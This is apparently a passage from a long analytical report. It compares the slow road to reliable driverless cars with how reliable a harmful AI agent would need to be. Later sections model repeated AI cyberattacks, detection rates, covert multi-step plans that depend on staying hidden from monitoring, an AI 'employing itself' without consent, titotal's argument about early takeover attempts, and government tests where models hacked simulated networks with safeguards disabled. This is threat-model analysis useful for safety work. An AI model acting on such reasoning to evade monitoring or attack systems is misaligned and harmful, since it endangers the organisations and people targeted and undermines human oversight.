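Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that learning to drive doesn't have to take long. They point out that teenagers can learn in a few months of occasional practice, and that some drive tolerably after only ten or twenty hours. They think software needs so much longer because it is less data-efficient, meaning that it learns less from each hour of experience. They see no reason why AI should not match or overtake people at this. If it does, the long feedback loop will no longer be necessary.

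However, a 16-year-old learning to drive has already been awake for about 80,000 hours, many of them in cars or beside roads. Twenty hours of driving practice adds only 0.025% to this experience. A learner driver is more like Waymo's software arriving in a new city than like a neural network with random weights.

In the United States, drivers aged 16 to 19 also have roughly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. This matters if the goal is superhuman driving, but it weakens the reply less than one might expect, because a threefold difference is only about half a nine of reliability. Drivers with three times the average American death rate would still cover about 30 million miles per death, and no known program comes close to that after 20 hours of training from scratch.

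The 80,000 hours are the more serious objection, but developers can give software prior experience too. Waymo built part of its driving software on Gemini, and its world model on a system that had learned from a huge collection of videos. The program that needed only 30 minutes of human driving data had first learned most of its skills through self-play in simulation, though it was also tested in simulation. Data efficiency therefore seems to be improving, as the AI Futures Project expects.

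A developer has to show that its software drives safely, however quickly the software learned. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short drive because we know from long experience how people who pass usually go on to drive, but nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of software. Even if the software had learned to drive in an afternoon, its developer would still need a few million miles of driving to get good evidence about injuries and hundreds of millions to get it about deaths. The forecasters say that the whole argument about slow feedback loops is about data efficiency, but more efficient learning would not remove the need to drive these miles.

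### From a perfect ride to a reliable service

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years since had been a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and like Vance, he thinks each further nine takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla got through two or three more in about five years.

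One good ride is very weak evidence that a driverless car is reliable. A faultless ten-mile ride rules out, at 95% confidence, only fault rates worse than about one every three miles. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, going from one nine of reliability to the ten nines that Vance estimated for human drivers would take between 15 and 23 years. This is a rough guide because Karpathy didn't say what he was counting. He also says driverless cars aren't finished, and won't be until people no longer need driving licences.

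Christiano drew a similar lesson from his lost bets, concluding that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than scores on academic tests suggest. But he doesn't expect the need for reliability to hold back every other use of AI as much as it held back driving. Most driving is easy, and the hard part is staying vigilant enough to avoid blunders in the rare moments that matter. Software engineers, by contrast, can test and rethink their code before anyone uses it. Christiano also warns against assuming that driving is easy for AI. Evolution has made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could be as hard for a machine as engineering or science.

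In 2019 Brooks argued that a machine with all human abilities could drive a car, so such a machine could not arrive before fully driverless cars. Urmson had estimated that those cars would take another 30 to 50 years to spread across the road network, and Brooks concluded that human-level AI was even further away. But a machine could be able to drive anywhere decades before such machines replaced most of the world's cars. The argument also applies only to AI that can do everything people can, so it doesn't rule out programs becoming superhuman at mathematics while driverless taxis still have trouble with traffic cones.

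Brooks's observations of the mistakes the cars still make are more convincing. He describes a Waymo car that came down his steep street in November 2025 while a delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot load, which stuck out into the car's path. The car tried three times to squeeze past, and each time he blocked it on foot. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around. The car eventually turned around too, and he infers that it had remote help.

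Brooks also objects to calling these services driverless when three groups of people support them: customer service staff, remote assistants, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing doors that passengers leave open. The remote assistants are relevant to how well the software drives. The gig workers mainly affect the cost of the service, since better driving software still couldn't close a door.

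### Practice elsewhere and the cost of errors

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, asked Narayanan what would happen if AI could learn mostly from games, code and simulated worlds, then carry its skills over to tasks with little data. In Cotra's example, ten million rounds of video-game practice might cut the number of real examples an AI needs to learn a job such as law from ten million to 10,000. Both agreed that this would be important evidence, and Narayanan said that such transfer, or a truly convincing simulation, would count strongly against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress.

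He also said that the harm errors cause matters separately from the difficulty of collecting data. He found AI research tools more useful than agents that shop online, because a research tool only writes text, while a shopping agent takes actions that can be costly. In driving, self-play has already cut one program's need for human recordings by a factor of 2,500, even more than in Cotra's example. That makes the data much easier to collect, but it doesn't make a crash any less harmful.

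Cotra doubted that engineers would always have to work slowly toward each additional nine of reliability. She suggested that AI might lack only one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples, and might become more reliable at many tasks once it had them. Narayanan replied that closing the gap between capability and reliability didn't have to take long, though he expected it to. Waymo's trouble on freeways fits Cotra's diagnosis fairly well. A driver who enters a closed lane by mistake can usually stop before hitting anyone, but only after noticing the mistake. In a sudden emergency, though, there may be no time to correct a mistake.

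### What delayed the cars

Six explanations for the delay are common, and all of them have some evidence behind them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it as the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Many years passed between flawless demonstration rides and a public service | Most documented failures involved familiar situations |
| Other people's behaviour | Programs trained by self-play often ignore priority rules | Waymo's safety advantage is especially large at intersections |
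| Costly errors | One crash led General Motors to suspend Cruise | Developers could make errors safely in simulation |
| Weak early learning methods | Google started in 2009, before modern deep learning | Newer companies with modern methods have not caught up |
| Limited onboard computing | The software must react at once, using little power | Gigaflow's network is tiny |
| Regulation, money and the pandemic | Permits and fleets take time, and ride-hailing slumped in 2020 | Several forecasts had already failed by 2019 |

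Weak methods probably explain much of the slow progress in the first decade. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company originally used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light had turned green, and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. In Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025), Dolgov recalled that the team had started with "technologies that were still evolving", and that each breakthrough brought it closer but revealed more complexity.

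If old methods were the whole explanation, a newcomer could skip those years. Tesla and the startups Wayve and Waabi are trying this with single networks that turn sensor signals directly into steering commands. None of them had a driverless service on Waymo's scale by late 2026. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems alone could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo would benefit if regulators believed that, and a rival could still prove it wrong.

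Limited computing power is also a constraint, but probably a smaller one. A chatbot can take ten seconds to work through a question, and a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. The computer also draws electricity from the car's battery. A 36-watt computer uses less than 1% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery in ten hours, but one that drew a hundred times as much would use about two thirds of it. But Gigaflow learned to drive well in simulation with only about six million adjustable weights. More computing power would probably help most with recognising and interpreting strange scenes, which Gigaflow didn't have to do.

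Delivery robots are the best comparison for isolating the effect of the consequences of errors. Starship's small robots travel along pavements at walking pace, and the company said they had made two million deliveries by October 2021, when driverless taxis were still rare. Like driverless cars, the robots had to deal with pedestrians and unexpected obstacles using the learning methods of the time, but they could stop almost anywhere without endangering anyone. The comparison isn't perfect, because low speed makes the task easier as well as safer, and Brooks notes that a remote operator can always take over such robots.

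Regulation, money and the pandemic affected when particular services opened. But Arizona already allowed driverless cars in 2019, when Waymo's trial there was still limited to 400 approved people, and the pandemic can't explain why a Tesla didn't drive itself across the country in 2017. Regulatory approval also doesn't always lead to immediate expansion. In August 2026, California approved a Waymo service area covering 18 counties, but Hubbard reports that the company planned to enter it gradually.

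Waymo's recent growth is some of the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. It went from three cities at the start of 2025 to the 14 that Compton reported in September 2026. According to Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), half of its first 20 million rides came in the seven months before May 2026. Waymo seems to have made a large effort once, to build software that worked and gather evidence for its safety, and then needed much less effort to add cities. Expansion should have stayed slow if every city had its own long list of dangerous surprises, or its own driving customs for the software to learn from scratch.

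Money may also explain part of this. Brooks notes that Waymo had raised $5.6 billion for its 2025 expansion. All 14 cities also have broadly similar American traffic rules. Growth has been uneven, and Hubbard found that California rides in September 2026 were only about 8% above the weekly peak in April.

Most likely, weak methods held driverless cars back until the late 2010s, and most of the delay after that came from the harm that driving errors can cause, combined with imperfect simulation. Developers couldn't let unproven software practise freely on the road, and they couldn't fully trust what it learned elsewhere. Rare events made both problems worse. There isn't enough evidence to tell how many years each cause added.

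### Three versions of the claim

People who cite driving as a counterexample may mean at least three things. The strongest claim is that simulation can't produce superhuman driving. If "superhuman" means having fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets, Waymo's record is strong evidence against this claim. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and even the harsh test in the previous section gives 54%. The company hasn't published results for the same software without its training in simulation, so outsiders can't tell how much simulation contributed. But software trained with simulation can become safer than average human drivers, at least within a limited domain and with people available to help.

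A more cautious version is that simulation can't do this alone, and so far no one has proved it wrong. Gigaflow learned entirely in simulation but never drove a real car in traffic, and the program in Tartu didn't learn who has priority at a junction. Waymo uses simulation but also relies on recorded driving, detailed maps and millions of driverless miles. Still, this doesn't show that simulation alone can't work. In the discussion with Cotra, Narayanan said that the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world skill developed purely or mostly in a lab, and gave self-driving as an example.

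A developer could test this by training a program only in simulation and then putting it in a real car. Given the American rate of reported injuries, driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be good evidence that the program was at least as safe as human drivers. The car would have to drive without a safety driver, and no responsible developer would allow that without a lot of earlier evidence from real roads, so the danger of errors would delay the test. The result would also depend on what counts as "only in simulation", because many simulators are built from recordings of real streets.

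The most modest version of the claim is that simulation produces superhuman driving later than it produces superhuman play in closed domains such as chess. This version holds even counting from DeepMind's introduction of AlphaZero. Gigaflow appeared more than seven years after that, and its results come only from simulators. Waymo's public service in Phoenix was running by 2022, but it depended on much more than simulation.

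Driving is a counterexample to the claim that a simulator and enough computing power will quickly make a program superhuman at any task. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that this happens when the simulator is exact and the score is clear, because driving has never met those conditions.

### Software, science and robots

Driving is also only one example, and a missed forecast should change people's minds only modestly. In 2016, Christiano gave Waymo and its rivals a 60% chance of reaching ten cities by July 2023. Suppose a sceptic had given them 10%. The failure was 40% likely by Christiano's estimate and 90% likely by the sceptic's, so it favours the sceptic by a little over two to one. That is some evidence, but not enough to settle how fast AI will progress at other tasks.

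Practice is much easier in software engineering than in driving. An AI agent can run its code on a real computer, often in the same conditions as the finished product, and a failed test harms nobody. The agent can also try again, whereas a driver can't take the same junction ten times and keep the best result. If an agent has an even chance of solving a problem at each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the tests catch every mistake, it has a 99.9% chance of solving the problem within ten attempts. But if the tests let through 1% of faulty programs, about 1% of the accepted programs will be faulty, however many attempts the agent makes.

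In October 2025, Karpathy nevertheless told Patel that serious software has the same problem as driving, because one mistake could expose the personal data of millions of people. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying in 2026 that things had "changed fundamentally" by December and that coding agents had "really started to actually work". By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Coding agents became very useful while they were still far less reliable than a good driver, because people and tests could catch many of their mistakes. The comparison with driving fits best where software controls something important and its errors are hard to undo.

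Mathematics is closer to chess. A program called a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, so an AI can discard thousands of failed attempts and lose little more than computing time. By late 2026, AI had proved several famous conjectures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower progress where learning requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug trials and economic policy, because society won't let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly. Much laboratory science falls between these extremes. A chemist has no exact simulator of every reaction, but most failed reactions waste only time and materials. AI can therefore learn from its failures, though only as fast as the laboratory can run the experiments.

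Robots that work around people have the most in common with driverless cars. They have to act in a world that no simulator reproduces exactly, and their mistakes can injure someone. A company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, where a machine that gets stuck under a sofa is only a nuisance. A walking humanoid robot, however, can fall on someone. Brooks estimates that the danger rises roughly with the cube of the robot's weight, so a robot twice as heavy is about eight times as dangerous. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by building lighter robots, but these are too weak to support an elderly person getting out of bed. He expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. He was too pessimistic about taxis, so his date may be wrong again, but robot makers face the same combination of poor simulation and dangerous mistakes that delayed the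 cars.

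## Whether a harmful AI agent must be as reliable as a driverless car

The slow arrival of driverless cars may seem like a reason to worry less about the dangers of AI. Developers needed many years to get from "pretty good" to good enough, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) still make mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't. If an AI needs something like the ten nines of reliability that Vance estimated for human drivers before it can have a large effect on the world, an agent that fails nine times out of ten can't be very dangerous.

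A harmful AI agent doesn't have to be as reliable as a driverless car. The car must be extremely reliable because the people who would suffer from its failures can keep it off the road. General Motors closed Cruise after a serious crash, and California took Waymo off its freeways over incidents in which the company reported no injuries. But an agent that tries to break into a company's network doesn't need the company's approval, and its failed attempts may do the company no harm and use only a little of the operator's computing time.

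Vance's ten nines measure how rarely drivers kill someone by accident. When a reader of *Humans are very reliable agents* asked whether deliberate killings should count as unreliability too, Vance replied that murder is more like misalignment, in which an AI has the wrong goals, than like error. The road death rate shows how seldom people fail to avoid harm, but not how competent someone has to be to cause harm on purpose.

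### Could an AI employ itself?

In the comments on the forum post *Why I take short timelines seriously*, one reader suggested that AI might follow driverless cars and prove very hard to improve from 99% reliability to the 99.9999% supposedly needed for productive work. Another asked why that would hold AI back, since it would still be highly skilled. The first reader replied that reliability is part of skill, and that a car that drives well 99% of the time and fatally crashes the other 1% is not a skilled driver. Similarly, a company would find an AI engineer with rare, inexplicable failures stressful to supervise. The reader concluded that people would not give such systems control of much, so AI would not transform the economy until it became more reliable.

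The reply was that an employer's standards may not matter: "The question is when can it employ itself." An AI that can earn money or gain access to computers without anyone's consent doesn't need an employer to find it reliable enough to hire.

A further comment pointed out that such an AI still faces practical limits. Suppose a robot assembles gears for other robots, and 1% of the time it wrecks itself and the equipment around it. If each wreck destroys more value than 99 successful jobs create, the robot is useless even to an AI with no boss. But by the same arithmetic, an agent that loses little when it fails can succeed only 1% of the time and still come out ahead, as long as it gains more from one success than it loses from 99 failures.

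An agent also needs computers, accounts and access, and it will usually get these from people. But they may demand much less reliability from it than from a driverless car. One commenter suggested using unreliable AI wherever a 1% failure rate does tolerable damage, such as in mines with only robots or in shops locked at night, and guessed that this could automate 25–50% of the world economy. An agent that people trust with ordinary office work already has some of the access it would need to do harm. A criminal can also run an agent to cause harm on purpose, and other people will bear most of the damage.

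### Attacks that an agent can repeat

If an agent has a probability p of succeeding at each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker needs a harmful AI agent to succeed only once. If the agent has a 10% success rate, 30 tries give a 96% chance of at least one success. Repetition works against the developer of a driverless car, who needs every trip to go well. A car that completes 99% of its trips safely has a 95% chance of at least one crash in 300 trips.

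Independence between tries is a strong assumption. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time against half of all networks and never succeeds against the rest. Its average success rate is still 10%, but 30 tries against a randomly chosen network give it only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once but never solved the other two. An attacker with many possible targets can ignore those the agent never succeeds against.

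A test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in spring 2026 provides an example. It simulated a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. At that rate, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. If every step were equally hard and the model could never recover from a mistake, a 30% chance of finishing would require only about 96% reliability at each step, which is less than two nines (99%).

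Attackers can't always keep trying, because somebody may catch them. Let d be the probability that a failed try leads to the agent being caught, which ends the attack. The agent succeeds at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails unnoticed and is back where it started. Its chance of eventual success, P, therefore satisfies P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, which gives:

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

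| Success rate per try | 5% of failures caught | 50% caught | All caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% | 50% |

Better detection hinders a weak agent more than a strong one. Raising the share of failures caught from 5% to 50% cuts the chance of eventual success by almost three quarters for an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts, but by less than a third for one that succeeds on 50%.

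A caught attempt counts towards d only if catching it also stops the attacker. Much cybercrime is dangerous because an attacker who is blocked can simply try again. A fraudster whose message lands in a spam folder can send another, and a hacker locked out of one company can move on to the next. An AI agent doing this kind of work can be far too unreliable to drive a car and still do a great deal of damage.

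### Defenders learn too

The formulas above treat p as fixed, but a failed attack can show defenders where they are weak. Suppose they learn enough from each failure to cut the agent's success rate by a fifth, from 10% to 8%, then to 6.4%. The chance of at least one success in 30 tries then drops from 96% to about 40%.

That requires defenders to notice the failures and share what they learn, because a company that hasn't heard about an attack on its neighbour will still be vulnerable. Attackers also learn and can switch to a better model when one comes out, but defenders can use the same models. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring using leading AI models to defend public bodies.

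The essay *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that the odds in a conflict between AI and people are not fixed, and that making society more resilient may be easier than giving AI the right goals. An AI in a data centre in the Amazon jungle could do little harm, while one in a connected society can rent computers anonymously and impersonate people online. The essay also argues that AI could be dangerous without exotic technology, because it is fast, remembers everything and plans well. On this view, how reliable an agent must be to do harm depends partly on how carefully people have protected the things it might attack.

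### One chance, or a hundred steps

Some attacks would put everyone on guard the first time they failed. Any failure would then end the attempt, so d is 1 and the chance of success is p. If p is 10%, an attacker might not think the attack worth trying, but everyone else would find that risk of catastrophe appalling, even though the agent would usually fail.

A single attempt does suffer badly from the gap between simulation and reality. A commenter on *Why I take short timelines seriously* imagined an AI that had learned to design airliners in a simulator. Its planes would eventually crash because the simulator was slightly wrong about materials, and pilots couldn't use its cockpits because the simulator was slightly wrong about people. The AI could improve with each real plane, but it couldn't get the first one right. An agent planning a single large attack has the same problem, since no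 simulator can predict exactly how governments and companies will respond.

Long plans have another problem. If a plan has 100 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole plan works with probability:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. An agent can get the same improvement by noticing and fixing nine out of ten of its mistakes. People routinely rely on such corrections. A reader of Vance's post recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to catch and correct them.

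Being able to repair mistakes helps an agent less if it has to stay hidden. The agent can fix a faulty program, but it can't make a suspicious bank employee forget a conversation. If each of 100 steps carries a 1% risk of exposure, the agent has a 37% chance of staying hidden throughout, even if it repairs every other kind of mistake. If better monitoring raises the risk to 5% a step, the chance falls to 0.6%.

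| Kind of harm | What a failure costs the agent | Reliability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable attacks, such as much cybercrime | Little, since it can try again or choose another target | Low |
| A single large attack | Probably its only chance | High for likely success, though even low odds endanger everyone else |
| A long covert plan | Time, if it can repair the mistake; the whole plan, if someone notices | High at every step, especially in staying hidden |

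The comparison with driving is therefore weakest for ordinary cybercrime and strongest for a secret plan that lasts months and involves many people.

### titotal's case that early attacks will fail

The blogger titotal has argued in two essays that early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, will be unreliable, and that this will give people some protection from it. Developers mainly fix the faults that matter for the jobs they want done. Nobody will debug the geopolitical skills of an AI that designs paperclips, and there is no training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. Programs have gone from mediocre to superhuman within months at games they can play against themselves, but driverless cars took far longer. titotal expects taking over the world to be more like driving, and thinks an AI will be able to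 attempt it long before it can succeed.

The second essay adds that the most overconfident AI will probably attack first. In one simple model, 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. Most of the estimates are reasonable, but the AI with the lowest one attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years, long before it is ready. The AIs can't wait until they are certain, because people might discover them or a rival might act first. The failed attack would alert everyone to the danger, and titotal expects a severe reaction, such as a worldwide ban on further development.

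titotal presents the numbers as illustrations and tests how far they can change. With ten AIs instead of 1,000, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years, which is still early. With three, it has a fair chance of being on time. In another version, AIs appear over 50 years and the preparation they need falls from 100 years to one. Here the early AIs are still preparing when much better ones arrive, so the first attack is on time. The protection therefore depends on how quickly AI improves.

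The model also assumes that the AIs make independent estimates. Copies of one program would tend to make the same mistake, as Waymo's cars did when seven of them drove into closed lanes on one day. If four fifths of the variance in the estimates were shared by all 1,000 AIs, the first attack would typically come after about seven years, which is only about as much warning as ten independent AIs would give.

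Readers also objected that a capable AI would know its own weaknesses and could avoid any step it had not practised while it slowly gathered money and influence. titotal doubted that a long plan could avoid such steps, because it would involve many unpredictable people. Another reader pointed out that developers keep improving software after the first version, and that by the time an AI works well enough to be useful, they may have removed enough faults to make it dangerous. The disagreement is largely about whether competence at ordinary work carries over to planning an attack. If it does, commercial debugging will also produce better attackers. Otherwise, the gap titotal described between attempting an attack and succeeding could last for years.

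A warning also has to change what people do. A clumsy attack could persuade them that AI isn't much of a threat, though titotal thinks they would catch on after several increasingly serious ones. After the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra had not been involved and still released it, followed by its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is only one case, and nobody is known to have died in it, so it doesn't refute titotal, who expects the strongest reaction when an AI deliberately kills people. But it suggests that a minor warning may not slow development much.

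titotal doesn't conclude that flawed AI is safe. An attack that fails to conquer the world could still kill thousands of people. Smaller crimes, such as robbing a bank or seizing control of a company, are also much easier than world conquest and attract more people, so titotal expects AI to help with those first.

### Harm that needs no competence

An AI can also do harm by accident, in which case the danger comes from its unreliability. titotal imagines a military drone that mistakes paintball players for soldiers, and a delivery system that sends smallpox samples to a food laboratory. Neither example requires malicious intent or a clever plan.

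Here the people affected, or at least their governments, may be able to refuse deployment, as they can with cars, but only if they know about the fault. Suppose an agent does serious damage once in 100,000 tasks. It has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 test tasks without an incident, yet it would cause about ten incidents a day in a service that handled a million tasks a day. The same arithmetic applies to fatal crashes, but a successful software service can reach a million users much faster than Waymo can build cars.

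Vance saw a related danger in the commercial drive for reliability. Companies have good reasons to remove the failures that customers notice, which could produce AI that appears safe, and almost always is, but fails catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Its long record of good behaviour would encourage people to give it more control.

### The network test of December 2026

AISI has since tested more capable models on a much harder simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the network in the spring test, it had strong security, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

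*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. A successful attempt by the newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If failed attempts cost about as much, 30 tries would cost roughly $5,000, so an attacker could afford to use an agent with a fairly low success rate.

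The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Because nobody could catch the model, d was effectively zero. The test therefore shows that the model could find a way in, but not whether it could have done so before a competent defender stopped it.

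Safeguards protect people only while attackers lack an equally capable model without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it. In 2025 AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and in later evaluations it found a smaller gap. It warned that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances as quickly.

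Twelve successes in a row would be very little evidence that a car was safe. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of the same record, so the test doesn't show that a model is even 90% reliable. But 78% is more than enough for an attacker who can try again. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability reflects this by setting no minimum success rate. A model meets it if it can carry out certain attacks on well-protected targets without human help, and AISI's results support applying it to both models.

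The same model did much worse as an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The two tests measured different skills, so their results can't be compared directly. But they show that a model can break into a company's network even if it falls short of what an employer wants, which was the point of the remark about an AI employing itself.

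### What a 50% time horizon means

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures an agent by its time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks the agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

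A car that completed half its trips would be useless, and the horizons get much shorter at higher success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. If h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for a success rate p is:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An older example is OpenAI's GPT-5, for which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimated horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a 1/β of about 1.23, which implies a horizon of about half a minute at 99%. The 99% figure is very rough because METR's curve fits short tasks badly. Like driverless cars, models sometimes fail at tasks that ought to be trivial.

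Even the 50% figures are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimate of about 12 hours for one model had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

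Time horizons are also more informative about some kinds of harm than others. METR's figures come mostly from software tasks with answers that a computer can check. A break-in is similar, because the agent can usually tell whether it has gained access and try again if it hasn't. A covert plan depends much more on judgement, including guesses about what other people suspect. METR found models weaker at tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

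### From one network to large-scale harm

Neither result shows that current AI could cause a disaster across a whole country. If an attack had to get into 20 particular organisations on the first try, before any of them raised the alarm, its chance of success would depend heavily on the success rate per organisation. The chance of getting into all 20 is 0.7% at a rate of 78%, the lowest that is reasonably consistent with AISI's 12 runs, and 82% at a rate of 99%. The test is consistent with both rates, and these calculations don't yet allow for defenders, safeguards and the head start.

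An agent can be much less reliable if it needs to get into any 20 organisations rather than 20 specific ones. If it tried 1,000 organisations and succeeded 10% of the time, it would get into about 100. Whether it could then do serious damage would depend on what those organisations controlled and how quickly they could recover.
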